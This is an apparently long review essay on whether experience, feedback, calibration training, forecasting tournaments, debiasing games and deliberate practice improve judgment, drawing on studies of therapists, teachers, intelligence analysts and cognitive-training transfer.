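Experience can improve accuracy without reducing overconfidence. Suppose a novice and an expert estimate how many months each of several projects will take, and both aim for ranges that contain the answer 90% of the time. For one project, the novice says 4 to 20 months, and the expert, whose best guess is closer to the truth, says 8 to 12. If each person's ranges contain the answer only half the time, the expert is more useful but just as overconfident. According to *Overconfidence over the lifespan*,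 experts and novices often compare this way, because experts' predictions are more accurate but their ranges are also narrower.

Some medical skills do improve with practice. In *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, Caddick, Fraundorf and colleagues count quick and accurate pattern recognition among the benefits of clinical experience. In a study that Larrick and Feiler describe, doctors diagnosed skin conditions from a photograph, a written list of everything visible in it, or the list followed by the photograph. Trainees were more accurate if they read the list first, probably because it pointed out features they would have missed. Dermatologists and family doctors did worse with the list. They already knew where to look, and the list gave irrelevant features the same prominence as important ones.

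The most recent evidence on therapists is more encouraging than Goldberg's, but it comes from an unusual setting. The psychologist Daryl Chow describes a 2026 study by Zumbul and Kivlighan of 45 trainee therapists and their 192 clients at a US university, where supervisors met the trainees every week and reviewed recordings of their sessions. Clients' distress fell as trainees accumulated hours with clients (d = 0.31), but the benefit of extra hours was no greater with later clients than with earlier ones. Chow takes this to mean that experience helped trainees with their current client but did not carry over to the next.

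A simpler explanation for some of the association may be that clients improved as treatment continued, since treatment lasted about 60 sessions on average and a trainee's hours rose during each client's therapy. With only about four clients per trainee, the study was a weak test of whether skill carried over from one client to the next. Because every trainee had close supervision, the results can't separate the effect of experience from the effect of having someone watch the recordings and point out mistakes.

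## Which kinds of feedback and training improve judgment?

In the laboratory, psychologists can separate the effects of experience and feedback, which the study of supervised trainee therapists could not do. They invent a task that nobody has practised and control what people find out about their answers. In one version, people guess the number on the back of a card from the size of a circle on the front and the positions of a line across the circle and a pointer on its edge. The experimenter decides how strongly each cue predicts the number and how much of the number is random. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) lists 315 publications on this kind of learning.

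### Learning from noisy outcomes

Outcome feedback, which means telling people what happened after each guess, can be enough to improve judgment when the task is fairly predictable. In a 1965 experiment that Holzworth summarizes, 57 people made 200 predictions from three cues, with a card turned over after each one to show the result. The best possible formula would have correlated with the outcomes at 0.83, and people's predictions reached about 0.73. After the first 40 trials, they relied most on the best cue and least on the worst.

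People learn much more slowly from noisier outcomes. Suppose a research manager predicts how useful projects will be on a 100-point scale. For a certain kind of project the right prediction is 60, but her rule gives 65. If luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, an outcome will land closer to her wrong prediction than to the right one about 10% of the time. If the standard deviation is 10 points, that will happen about 40% of the time, and she would need the average of 25 outcomes to learn as much as she would from one outcome in the first case.

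The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer spent much of the 1970s studying how people cope with prediction tasks that are partly random. He found that the less predictable a task was, the less consistent people became, giving different predictions when they saw the same cues again. Telling them that the task was partly random did not help, and neither did telling them to use a statistical strategy. Many participants who were given an entirely random task never realized it was random. In his 1980 paper *In one word: Not from experience*, Brehmer blamed people's habits of looking for confirming evidence, disregarding negative information and assuming that a causal rule must exist.

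Outcome feedback can worsen predictions even when people already know the right rule. In a 1977 dissertation, Howson gave all participants complete instructions for a task, and those who then saw noisy outcomes predicted worse than those who saw none. They may have treated each unlucky result as a reason to change a correct rule.

Still, people improve with practice more than Brehmer's title suggests. *Determinants of linear judgment*, a meta-analysis of lens-model studies, includes 163 sets of results from people who had a chance to learn. Over an average of 103 trials, the correlation between their judgments and the outcomes rose from about 0.41 to 0.59. However, the analysis found no evidence that outcome feedback caused the improvement. Judges who received no feedback also improved, perhaps because repetition made them more consistent. Brehmer had found that practice reduced the random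 error in people's predictions without changing their systematic mistakes.

### Being told what predicts the outcome

Cognitive feedback compares how a person uses the cues with how well each cue predicts the outcome. The manager might learn, for instance, that she gives an applicant's record three times as much weight as the pilot experiment, although the pilot result predicts the outcome better.

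Todd and Hammond tested this in 1965 with 72 students and the circle cards. Students who could compare how much they relied on each cue with how well it predicted the number on the back learned more than those who saw only the number. Seeing the number as well gave them no further advantage.

This kind of feedback combines three types of information. Task information describes how the cues relate to the outcome, cognitive information describes how the person has been using the cues, and functional validity information describes how closely the person's judgments correspond to the task. *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information* (Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues, 1992) found that people improved only if they got task information. *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration* (1994) reports the same result from a second experiment,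 in which the layout and amount of detail made little difference.

The meta-analysis also found that task information increased learning, but found no evidence that information about a person's own use of the cues did. It is weaker evidence than the randomized studies because it compares different experiments, mostly simple laboratory ones. One exception was a 1977 experiment with 160 students and highly correlated cues, in which students who received no task information matched the correct weights better than those who did.

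People seem to benefit more from learning how the world works than from learning how they think. But a teacher must already know which cues predict the outcome, and a field with that knowledge could often use a formula instead of a judge.

### When feedback makes performance worse

Outside these laboratory tasks, the effects of feedback vary widely. In a 1996 meta-analysis, Kluger and DeNisi collected 607 comparisons between people who received feedback on their performance and people who did not. The average effect was d = 0.41, so if performance follows a bell curve, the typical person with feedback did better than about 66% of those without it. But in 38% of the comparisons, the people with feedback did worse.

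Some of those negative results must be due to chance. The comparisons involved 23,663 observations, an average of about 39 each. If every comparison had 39 observations and feedback always had an effect of 0.41, chance would make only about one in ten results negative. The other negative results suggest that some feedback impairs performance.

In Kluger and DeNisi's explanation, people compare feedback with a standard. Someone who falls short may try harder, but she may also lower her standard, give up or dismiss the feedback. They also argue that feedback works best when it keeps her attention on the task. A researcher who learns that she keeps underestimating how long debugging takes knows what to correct. If she learns only that she is the worst estimator in her group, she may worry about her reputation instead. That distraction matters more on complex tasks, which leave less attention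 to spare.

Their data covered many kinds of performance, so 0.41 is not an estimate of how much feedback improves judgment. A person judging noisy outcomes can also do worse simply by changing a good rule after bad luck, even if she stays focused on the task.

### Calibration training

Calibration is easier to train than accuracy, because people can practise on any questions with known answers. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* gives the example of someone who finds that she is right only 65% of the time when she feels 80% confident. She can then say 65% instead. People who rely on her answers will have a better idea of how far to trust them, even though the answers themselves are no more accurate.

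In the classic experiment, reported in *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), participants completed 11 sessions, each with 200 probability judgments followed by detailed feedback. They became much better calibrated, but almost all the improvement came immediately after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of participants were already well calibrated on some tasks before training.

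Such fast learning followed by almost none looks more like a single correction than a skill that grows with practice. Kelly and Mandel (2024) found evidence for this interpretation in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, a study of 70 Canadian intelligence analysts who took a three-to-four-hour commercial online course. The course included calibration tests, a version of Klein's premortem and an exercise with imaginary bets. In the exercise, someone who feels 80% sure of an answer chooses between winning $1,000 if it is right and spinning a wheel that gives her an 80% chance of winning $1,000. If she prefers the wheel, she is less than 80% sure.

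Before and after the course, the analysts answered two kinds of questions about city populations. For one kind they gave ranges meant to contain the answer 90% of the time, and for the other they judged statements true or false and said how confident they were. Their ranges were much too narrow before the course and far better calibrated after it (d = 1.05). But the analysts were already underconfident about the true-or-false statements, and the course made them more underconfident.

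The analysts' average overconfidence across the two tasks fell from 21 percentage points to 1. The final average was close to zero because they were still overconfident on one task but underconfident on the other, and the errors cancelled out. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered confidence rather than teaching analysts to recognize when they were likely to be right. The study had no untrained comparison group, but a general effect of repeating the test would not easily explain why one kind of judgment improved while the other got worse.

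Stone and Opel (2000) separated these abilities more directly in an earlier experiment, in which people judged slides of artworks. Feedback on their performance reduced their overconfidence. Teaching them about art made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but also more overconfident. A training course may therefore need both performance feedback and teaching about the subject.

Shorter training has had mixed results. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice followed 153 business students who each made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Students showed modest gains in calibration and accuracy after less than half an hour of the more challenging training. The researchers called the study exploratory. They compared students by matching them on other characteristics, so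 unmeasured differences may explain some of the gains.

Martin and Mandel ran a stricter test in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (2025), with 610 people in one experiment and 871 in another. Participants chose the larger of two cities and said how confident they were. One group then learned whether each answer was right, and another also got a score that rewarded good calibration and a summary of their over- or underconfidence. Neither group's calibration improved. Martin and Mandel note that successful methods have usually involved intensive sessions with experienced facilitators. Their result makes it doubtful that an app can produce the same benefit just by showing people their scores.

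### From political experts to forecasting tournaments

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts on questions whose answers, unlike city populations, could not yet be looked up. He asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to give probabilities for outcomes such as whether a country's economy would grow faster, slower or at about the same rate. He reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

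The experts did little better than well-informed people outside their specialties, and worse than simple statistical rules that projected recent trends. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. The single-theory experts did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialties, where they knew enough to build a convincing story.

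Larrick and Feiler point out that these experts, unlike weather forecasters, got late and ambiguous feedback on situations that often had no close precedents. Tetlock observed experts without trying to train them, so his results don't show whether better conditions would help.

The US intelligence community's research agency sponsored a forecasting tournament that started in 2011. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes such contests as a fair way to discover which people, teams or algorithms give the most accurate probabilities. Five university-based groups competed, and the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. According to *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events in the first two years. The participants were volunteers with above-average intelligence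 and political knowledge.

In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues credit their forecasting project's success to training, teaming and tracking. The project randomly assigned people to receive training or none, and to work alone or in a team. Both training and teamwork improved accuracy. The training explained common biases and taught people to average estimates when they had several, and to start from a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases. For example, to estimate the chance that a president will lose office within six months, a forecaster can first find out how often presidents have lost office in a period that long. Team members shared information and discussed their reasons.

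Tracking meant putting the top 2% of forecasters together in elite teams after the first year. Because luck contributes to any top score, these "superforecasters" should have done somewhat worse the next year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports no such decline two years in a row. This is good evidence of lasting skill, but nobody can tell how much of their later success came from their own ability rather than their excellent teammates.

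The tournament measured accuracy by averaging squared gaps, as in the example of the researcher's ten project forecasts, but added up the gaps for every possible answer. This is the Brier score:

B = (1/N) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − oᵢⱼ)²

Here N is the number of questions, and fᵢⱼ is the probability that a forecaster gave to answer j on question i. The value of oᵢⱼ is 1 if that answer turned out to be right and 0 if it did not. Zero is a perfect score and 2 is the worst possible. (Adding up the gaps for "yes" alone gives half as much.)

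Suppose a forecaster gives "yes" a 70% chance. If the event happens, she scores (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. If it doesn't, she scores (0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.98. If she says 70% on ten questions and seven of the events happen, her average is (7 × 0.18 + 3 × 0.98) / 10 = 0.42. Answering 50% every time would have given her 0.50.

Over four years of tournaments, training that took less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with no training. A well-calibrated forecaster who always gave her preferred answer a 70% chance would have to raise both her accuracy and her confidence to about 73% to 75% to improve that much. Her score would then be between about 0.37 and 0.39.

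Some of the training effect could be better calibration rather than a better sense of what will happen. Someone who is right 65% of the time but always says 80% has a score of 0.50. If she starts saying 65%, her score falls to 0.455, a 9% improvement, though she knows no more about politics. The training as a whole helped, but we can't tell from the comparison with untrained forecasters which of its lessons improved the scores.

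### Why short-range success doesn't settle the long-range case

Most tournament questions resolved within about a year. That made scoring possible, but also gave forecasters advantages they would lose on questions that take a decade to resolve. They could update their forecasts as news arrived, and their score on a question was averaged over every day it was open, including the easy final days. They also found out regularly how they had done.

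A forecaster with an excellent short-range record can still be badly wrong about the long run. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening in any given month, but she thinks the chance is 1%. Over three months, the true probability is about 6% and her forecast is 3%. Her mistake adds less than 0.002 to her expected Brier score, so she could answer dozens of three-month questions without noticing it. Over ten years, the true probability is about 91% and her forecast is 70%. The same mistake now adds about 0.09, roughly 50 times as much.

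This example assumes that the monthly chance stays the same. It may change for reasons nobody has thought of, and reference classes become less useful as the world becomes less like the past. In Tetlock's early research, accuracy declined towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. His later analysis of forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, some for 25 years ahead, was more encouraging about some subjects. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change.

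Long-range accuracy therefore seems to depend partly on the subject, and a good one-year record justifies some confidence in longer-range forecasts but doesn't replace testing them. The researcher choosing between projects A and B could reasonably expect tournament-style training to help her predict whether A will produce a clear result in six months. Whether B's conclusions will hold for much more capable models is more like Tetlock's original questions than the tournament's.

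### Training against specific biases

Other researchers have tried to correct particular reasoning errors instead of improving forecasts as a whole. Larrick and Feiler complain that many courses on decision making only demonstrate biases. They cite work by Carey Morewedge and colleagues as evidence that repetition with accurate feedback can correct these biases.

In experiments published in 2015, Morewedge's team gave people a single session with either a video that explained biases or a computer game in which players made decisions, were shown how biased their choices had been and practised again. The training targeted biases including confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more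 later. The videos reduced it by at least 19% both times.

Those effects lasted longer than critics of such training might expect, but the follow-up tests used problems designed to expose the same biases. People may recognize such problems and remember what to do, but still fail to notice the bias in an ordinary meeting.

Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge addressed this objection in 2019 with 290 graduate students. All of them played a debiasing game and worked on a business case in their normal courses, but some happened to play before the case and others after. Nobody told them that the two were connected. In the case, modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, students had to decide whether a racing team should compete despite a history of engine failures. They would probably choose to race if they examined only the evidence in front of them, but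 looking for evidence against racing could reveal that the failures were linked to cold weather. Students who had already played the game were less likely to choose to race, and their written analyses suggested that they had searched for evidence less one-sidedly.

This is better evidence than another laboratory quiz, because the students had no reminder to watch for bias. But the course timetable determined who trained first, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and each student made only one decision. The right answer was also the cautious one, so a game that only made students more hesitant would have produced the same choices, much as the analysts' calibration course improved their ranges by lowering their confidence in everything. The students' written analyses are some evidence against that explanation. A second case, in which the evidence against racing looked alarming but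 turned out to be weak, would test that explanation properly.

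## Can deliberate practice work where there are no proven methods or standards?

Calibration courses and debiasing games use questions with known answers, so a trainer can quickly tell whether someone has improved. Many professions have nothing comparable. A violin teacher knows what good playing sounds like and which exercises help a student get there, but someone who trains managers may know neither.

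### What a field needs first

The strict definition of deliberate practice describes one learner and one teacher, but the teacher can only do her job if her field already has four things:

1. People agree on how to measure performance.
2. Some people reliably do better than others on that measure.
3. There are exercises known to improve performance.
4. There are teachers who know these exercises and can tell which one a particular student needs.

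The last three depend on the first. Without a measure, nobody can identify the best performers, test an exercise or tell a good teacher from a popular one. Ericsson and Harwell prefer objective measures such as race times, which allow comparisons between athletes from different countries or centuries. A coach's ratings don't allow such comparisons, because another coach might have rated the same player differently.

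School teaching does not easily meet the first requirement. Ericsson and Harwell describe a study that looked for deliberate practice among teachers by asking which activities took effort and helped them improve. Preparing lesson materials was among the highly rated activities. "Expert" teachers then kept a diary for a week, but the researchers counted anyone with more than ten years of experience as an expert and never measured how well they taught. Pupils' test scores would be a partial measure, though they also depend on the pupils' homes and previous teachers.

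Management is harder still, because a company's results depend on its market, its staff and decisions made before the manager arrived, and she may leave before her own decisions show results. In their book *Peak* (2016), Ericsson and the science writer Robert Pool list business management, teaching and engineering among the fields with no objective criteria for superior performance. They therefore don't expect these fields to have accumulated much knowledge about how to practise.

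Psychotherapists can measure their results by having patients fill in questionnaires about their symptoms before and after treatment, but they lack training methods that clearly improve those results. Miller, Hubble and Chow (2018) report that average outcomes have been flat for more than five decades. Vaz, McLeod and Nissen-Lie (2025), in *Rethinking Psychotherapy Training and Supervision*, argue for deliberate practice partly because it is unclear whether traditional supervision makes therapists more effective. *A 21st Century Principle-Based Training Approach to Psychotherapy* points out that supervisors usually discuss a session some time after it ends. Trainees therefore rarely get immediate feedback on what they said to a patient.

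### Ericsson's method for building a training programme

Ericsson did not think that a field without proven methods had to give up. His "expert-performance approach" is a way to develop them:

1. Find people whose performance is reproducibly superior, going by results rather than titles or years of experience.
2. Capture their skill in a representative task that everyone can attempt under the same conditions. In chess, the task is to choose a move in an unfamiliar position from a real game.
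3. Study how they do it. They might think aloud during the task, or recall a situation after a brief look at it, so that researchers can compare them with weaker performers.
4. Design exercises that build the skills the best performers turn out to have, with feedback on each attempt.

The second step is useful because it replaces a slow, noisy outcome with a quick test. A chess player's rating reflects many games, but a researcher can test a player on 20 positions in an afternoon. The test is good only to the extent that people who improve on the positions also start winning more games.

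If nobody can identify the best performers, the method can't get past its first step. Ericsson and Pool suggest asking professionals whom they turn to for help with their hardest cases, and checking what those recommendations are based on. This is better than asking who is famous, but it still relies on reputation, which had no clear relationship with accuracy in Burgman and colleagues' workshops. Self-assessment is unreliable too. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Development of Highly Effective Psychotherapists* (Chow, Miller and colleagues, 2015) cites research showing that therapists overestimate their own effectiveness by about 65% on average.

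If the method started with the wrong people, the later steps would still appear to work. Someone could record how the most admired astrologers read a birth chart, work out which features they attend to, and train novices until their readings matched. The novices would steadily get better at matching the astrologers but still be unable to predict anything.

### How many patients does it take to find a good therapist?

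Even when patients' outcomes are measured, it takes a lot of data to identify the best therapists. *Transforming the effectiveness and equity of a psychological therapy service* (James, Saxon and Barkham, 2024) puts the usual "therapist effect", the share of variance in outcomes due to differences between therapists, at 5% to 7%. Most of the rest comes from the patients, their circumstances and chance.

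The reliability of a therapist's average result depends on the therapist effect (ρ) and the number of patients (n):

reliability = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the therapist effect (ρ) is 5%, the reliability is 0.34 after ten patients and 0.68 after 40. It takes 76 patients to reach 0.8, a common standard for a dependable measure. With a therapist effect of 1%, as in the university counselling centre where therapists did not improve with experience, it would take almost 400 patients.

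A small therapist effect can still matter to patients. James and colleagues describe an earlier study with an effect of 6.6%, in which 19 therapists had consistently below-average results. If their patients had seen an average therapist instead, an estimated 265 more would have recovered. Psychotherapy can therefore complete Ericsson's first step, but only where clinics collect outcome scores for years.

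### Do better therapists practise more?

Chow and colleagues had such data on 69 therapists in a British network and 4,580 of their clients. They asked the therapists how much time they spent outside work trying to improve their skills, such as by reviewing difficult cases or thinking through past sessions. Only 17 answered, and 15 of those reported their practice hours. The seven from the most effective quarter of the network reported about 2.8 times as many hours of solitary practice as the other eight.

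This ratio became a popular argument for deliberate practice in psychotherapy, but solitary practice explained only 0.3% of the variance in clients' outcomes (p = 0.037). That is a weaker objection than it seems, because differences between therapists accounted for only 5.1% of the variance in the full sample. If the two figures are comparable, practice explained about 6% of those differences. A bigger concern is that solitary practice was one of four measures of time the researchers tested, and its result would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for four tests.

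The volunteers were also unrepresentative. In the published rankings, eight of the 17 therapists in the top quarter answered the questionnaire, compared with one of the 18 in the bottom quarter. Much of what they called practice, such as going over a session in their heads, gave them no feedback on whether a different response would have worked better.

Janse, Bakker-Brehm and colleagues (2023), in *Therapists' self-assessment of time spent on learning activities*, repeated the 2015 study with 40 therapists and 2,424 outpatients. Neither the therapists' total learning time nor their time on any particular activity predicted patients' outcomes. Therapists may have misremembered their hours in both studies, but the larger study does not support the earlier result.

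### Training improves the skills that trainers rate

Randomized trials offer more encouraging evidence on whether deliberate practice can teach particular therapeutic skills. Nurse, O'Shea and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of deliberate practice on skill performance in therapeutic practice*, reviewed nine papers from seven trials, each with 36 to 109 participants, mostly students. The practice groups practised skills such as expressing empathy or responding to a client who resists change, while the comparison groups mostly had lectures, demonstrations and discussions. The practice groups did better on the main measures in all nine papers. Two trials tested people again, after five weeks and after four months, and at least part of the advantage remained.

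Few of these programmes met the strict definition. Of the 11 studies in the review, including two without a comparison group, only five gave learners an expert coach and only one set personal goals. *Improving responses to challenging scenarios in therapy* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 72 people either to training with coaching, individual goals, targeted feedback and repeated attempts, or to reflecting on their own performance. The trained group handled difficult scenarios better, including new ones, and the other group did not change.

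These results are good evidence that rehearsal with feedback teaches specific responses better than listening or reflecting does. They are weaker evidence for Ericsson's claims about individual teaching, because some programmes with automated feedback also beat the comparison group. The tests also closely resembled what the trained groups had practised.

Some of the tests may be useful representative tasks. In one, therapists respond to recordings of difficult clients, and raters score their warmth, empathy and other interpersonal skills. *Does Practice Make Perfect?* (Lagerberg, Boswell and colleagues, 2024) notes that scores on this test predict how well therapists' patients do. But a therapist who scores well without training may also be more patient or attentive in ways the test doesn't measure, so teaching someone else to give the same responses might not help their patients as much.

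### It is less clear that patients benefit

Lagerberg and colleagues ran a pilot trial with real patients. They randomly assigned 37 Swedish therapists to eight weekly online sessions, each with 55 minutes of role-play, or to a waiting list. Participants took turns playing a client, a therapist and an observer who gave feedback. In one role-play, the client doubted that the treatment was a good fit. Before and after the course, patients rated their working alliance with their therapist, meaning how well the two worked together.

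The ratings fell in the trained group (d = −0.40) and rose in the waiting-list group (d = 0.49), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). This is poor evidence that the training did harm. Therapists recruited their own patients and collected ratings for only about 6% of sessions after the course, and ten of the 19 on the waiting list collected none. Participants also got feedback from one another instead of from an expert, so the trial might have tested a weak version of deliberate practice, though it was the version that a busy profession could most easily adopt.

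In *The feasibility and acceptability of automated feedback and deliberate practice*, Malins, Figueredo and Saxon (2026) measured both therapists' skills and their clients' symptoms. Nine therapists did 32 hours of training over ten weeks, using automated predictions of how their clients would fare. Their rated skills improved greatly (d = 2.57). The share of clients who reliably improved rose from 58% to 61% for depression and from 65% to 75% for anxiety, but neither change was statistically significant. The study had no untrained group, and with 97 clients before the training and 79 during it, the margin of error on each difference was about 14 percentage points.

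Such studies are usually too small to settle whether patients benefit. The correlation between working alliance and the results of therapy is about 0.28. If a course raised alliance by half a standard deviation and the whole correlation were causal, patients' results would improve by 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14 standard deviations. A trial would need about 800 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, and more if patients of the same therapist tend to have similar results.

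Larger studies have followed whole clinics, without comparison groups. At a counselling centre in Calgary that introduced outcome feedback and deliberate practice, 153 therapists improved by an average of d = 0.035 a year over seven years. This contrasts with the slight decline at the university centre, but nobody can tell which part of the programme helped. James and colleagues followed 35 practitioners at an underperforming service in England's National Health Service through two rounds of changes. Patients' outcomes improved most during the first round, which managers led. The second gave practitioners individual feedback based on deliberate-practice principles, and differences between them shrank by more than 60%.

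In *A Systematic Review of Deliberate Practice in Psychotherapy* (2025), Diamond, Wlodek and colleagues found 20 studies, only three of which met the current definition of deliberate practice. They judged the evidence too preliminary to show whether it improves patients' outcomes. A planned trial with 240 trainees may be a more informative test. Its protocol, *Effects of deliberate practice and structured feedback in psychotherapy training (DeeP)*, includes following the treatment of the trainees' patients.

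### Coaching for schoolteachers

Teaching has much better trial evidence, though its measures of performance are incomplete. A coach typically watches a teacher's lessons, discusses them with her and helps her work on specific techniques. *The Effect of Teacher Coaching on Instruction and Achievement* (Kraft, Blazar and Hogan, 2018) pooled 60 studies with designs that could establish cause and effect. Coaching improved the quality of instruction by 0.49 standard deviations and pupils' achievement by 0.18. If test scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil of a coached teacher would score higher than about 57% of pupils whose teachers weren't coached.

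As in psychotherapy, coaching had a larger effect on the professionals than on the people they were meant to help. But here the effect on pupils was clearly above zero, so coaching can be worthwhile even when there is no complete measure of good teaching. Much of the evidence came from literacy programmes for young children in the United States, where coaches had a fairly well-defined skill to teach and tests could measure whether pupils were learning it. Coaching may not work as well for less measurable parts of the job, such as making pupils curious. Larger programmes also had only a fraction of the effect of smaller ones, possibly because good coaches are scarce.

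### Choosing what to practise

The teaching trials support purposeful practice on well-defined parts of a job, provided there is separate evidence that those parts matter. A therapist can reasonably practise responding to a client's doubts about treatment, because the alliance between therapist and client is related to recovery and she can try several responses in an hour. She should be less confident that the practice will make her a better therapist overall.

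People risk practising whatever is easiest to score. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists* describes an experiment in which 151 people without therapy training practised with a chatbot that played a client. Among those who received automated feedback, the share of responses that reflected the client's words back was 91% higher than in the comparison group, and it was still 76% higher after the feedback stopped. That is impressive learning, but reflecting is useful only if it helps the client, and someone who does it constantly might be irritating to talk to even as her score keeps rising.

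Chow's *Can "Deliberate Practice" Make Things Worse?* cites an argument that expertise in therapy should mean better results for clients, not a better performance by the therapist. A clinic can apply that standard by checking clients' scores every year or so, even if therapists practise on something quicker to measure. A researcher choosing between two projects has no such scores. She could practise finding flaws in experimental designs, since a colleague can often show her what she missed. But a flawless experiment can still answer a question that wasn't worth asking, and she wouldn't learn to recognise that from this kind of practice.

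## Do trained thinking skills carry over to different problems?

A researcher who practises finding flaws in experimental designs will probably get better at finding flaws in other designs. Psychologists call this near transfer, because the new task closely resembles the trained one. She may also hope the practice will make her a better thinker in general, and so help her choose projects. That would be far transfer, which is improvement on tasks that have little in common with the trained one.

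Two tasks can differ in many ways at once, which makes "far" hard to pin down. Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci, in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), proposed nine dimensions for describing transfer. Three concern what the person has learned: whether it is a specific procedure or a general principle, whether it should improve her speed, her accuracy or her choice of approach, and whether she has to remember it and notice for herself that it applies. The other six concern the context. Suppose the researcher solves physics puzzles at a workshop, hoping that this will help her choose between projects A and B:

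| Context | Physics puzzle | Choice of project |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Mechanics | AI systems |
| Physical setting | A classroom | Her office |
| Time | The same afternoon | Months later |
| Purpose | An exercise | A decision about her job |
| Social setting | Alone | With colleagues and funders |
| Format | A written problem with one answer | Papers, conversations and unfinished results |

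By this account, applying skills from the puzzles to the choice would be far transfer. Barnett and Ceci argue that no single number can summarize how much far transfer occurs, because studies differ on so many dimensions.

### Shared elements

In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested the then-common belief that exercising a mental ability such as observation or attention strengthens it for every use. In one experiment, a few people practised estimating the areas of rectangles, learned the true area after each guess, and became much more accurate. Their estimates for other shapes usually improved less, and all but one person improved more on shapes that resembled the practice rectangles.

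Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements. An element could be a fact, such as what 49 square centimetres looks like, or an idea. For example, someone who discovered that he tended to underestimate areas could correct for this with any shape. This theory predicts a lot of near transfer and little far transfer, but it allows for a useful idea to help with very different tasks.

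### Chess, music and working memory

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability. Chess might make people smarter, or smarter people might be more likely to take it up. To find out which, researchers have to teach chess to some people and not to others.

*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) summarizes three meta-analyses of such experiments with children and young adolescents. The experimenters taught chess, music or exercises in working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time. They then tested other abilities, such as mathematics, reading and intelligence. The results depended heavily on whether the comparison group carried on as usual (a passive control group) or spent the time on a different activity (an active control group).

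| Training and outcome | Effect against passive controls | Effect against active controls |
|---|---|---|
| Music, on other abilities | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory, on other abilities | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory, on other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The chess experiments had an average effect of 0.34 standard deviations, but the only one with an active control group had an effect of 0.10.

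How much chess lessons seem to help can depend on the comparison group. In an invented example, children who take chess lessons improve by six points on a mathematics test, children who carry on as usual improve by three, and children who take equally lively checkers lessons improve by five. Chess seems to add three points compared with carrying on as usual, but only one compared with checkers. The other two points may come from the excitement of a new activity, or from expecting to improve.

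The last row of the table shows that the effect on other memory tasks hardly changed against active controls. If enthusiasm alone had produced the gains, this effect should have shrunk too, so near transfer from working-memory training looks real.

In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), Sala, Aksayli and colleagues extended this work to video games and other age groups with a second-order meta-analysis, which pools the results of other meta-analyses. It covered 332 samples with 21,968 participants. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 across all studies and 0.04 in studies with active controls. It fell to 0.00 when they also corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. The effects varied no more between types of training than chance would produce, so there was no sign that one type worked while the others failed.

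The estimate is exactly zero partly because of their method. When their main test for publication bias found no clear benefit, they generally chose whichever corrected estimate was closest to zero. Some of the alternatives were negative, so this rule did not always count against training. The uncorrected estimate of 0.04 is also tiny.

The small groups in these studies help explain why some early experiments looked promising. In 2008, Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that working-memory training improved scores on a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. But the typical group in this literature had only about 20 people, and Sala and colleagues calculate that an experiment needs about 175 per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3. With small groups, only unusually large effects reach statistical significance, and many of those are flukes.

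### Disputes about the control groups

Researchers disagree about what makes a control group active. In *Cognitive training*, Gobet and Sala argue that the alternative activity should be mentally demanding and that participants should expect it to help. They describe a laboratory in Padua that repeatedly found medium to large benefits from one kind of working-memory training in older adults. Its control groups often filled in questionnaires about their lives, which nobody would expect to improve their thinking. Other laboratories found small effects or none with the same training.

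In 2020 Jacky Au and colleagues concluded the opposite, that active and passive control groups perform about equally well. Gobet and Sala reply that this analysis mixed near transfer with far transfer and included some experiments more than once. The mixing matters because the type of control group made little difference to near transfer in Sala and Gobet's data too.

A control group can also hide an effect if it practises the skill being tested. Bigand and Tillmann (2021), in *Near and far transfer*, found this problem in some of the experiments in a later meta-analysis of music training by Sala and Gobet. For example, music students and children who had been practising the sounds of words both took a test on the sounds of words. Equal scores would not show that music had no effect, since it might have helped as much as direct practice. Bigand and Tillmann removed 21 comparisons of this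 kind and found an effect of 0.23 in their reanalysis.

Their objection is fair, and it makes "no effect" too strong a conclusion for music. An effect of 0.23 is still small. If scores follow a bell curve, the average child with music lessons would do better than about 59% of children without them. The data were also already public when Bigand and Tillmann chose which comparisons to remove. For a parent who cares only about reading, the comparison they removed is the most useful one, because it shows whether music lessons are a better use of time than reading lessons.

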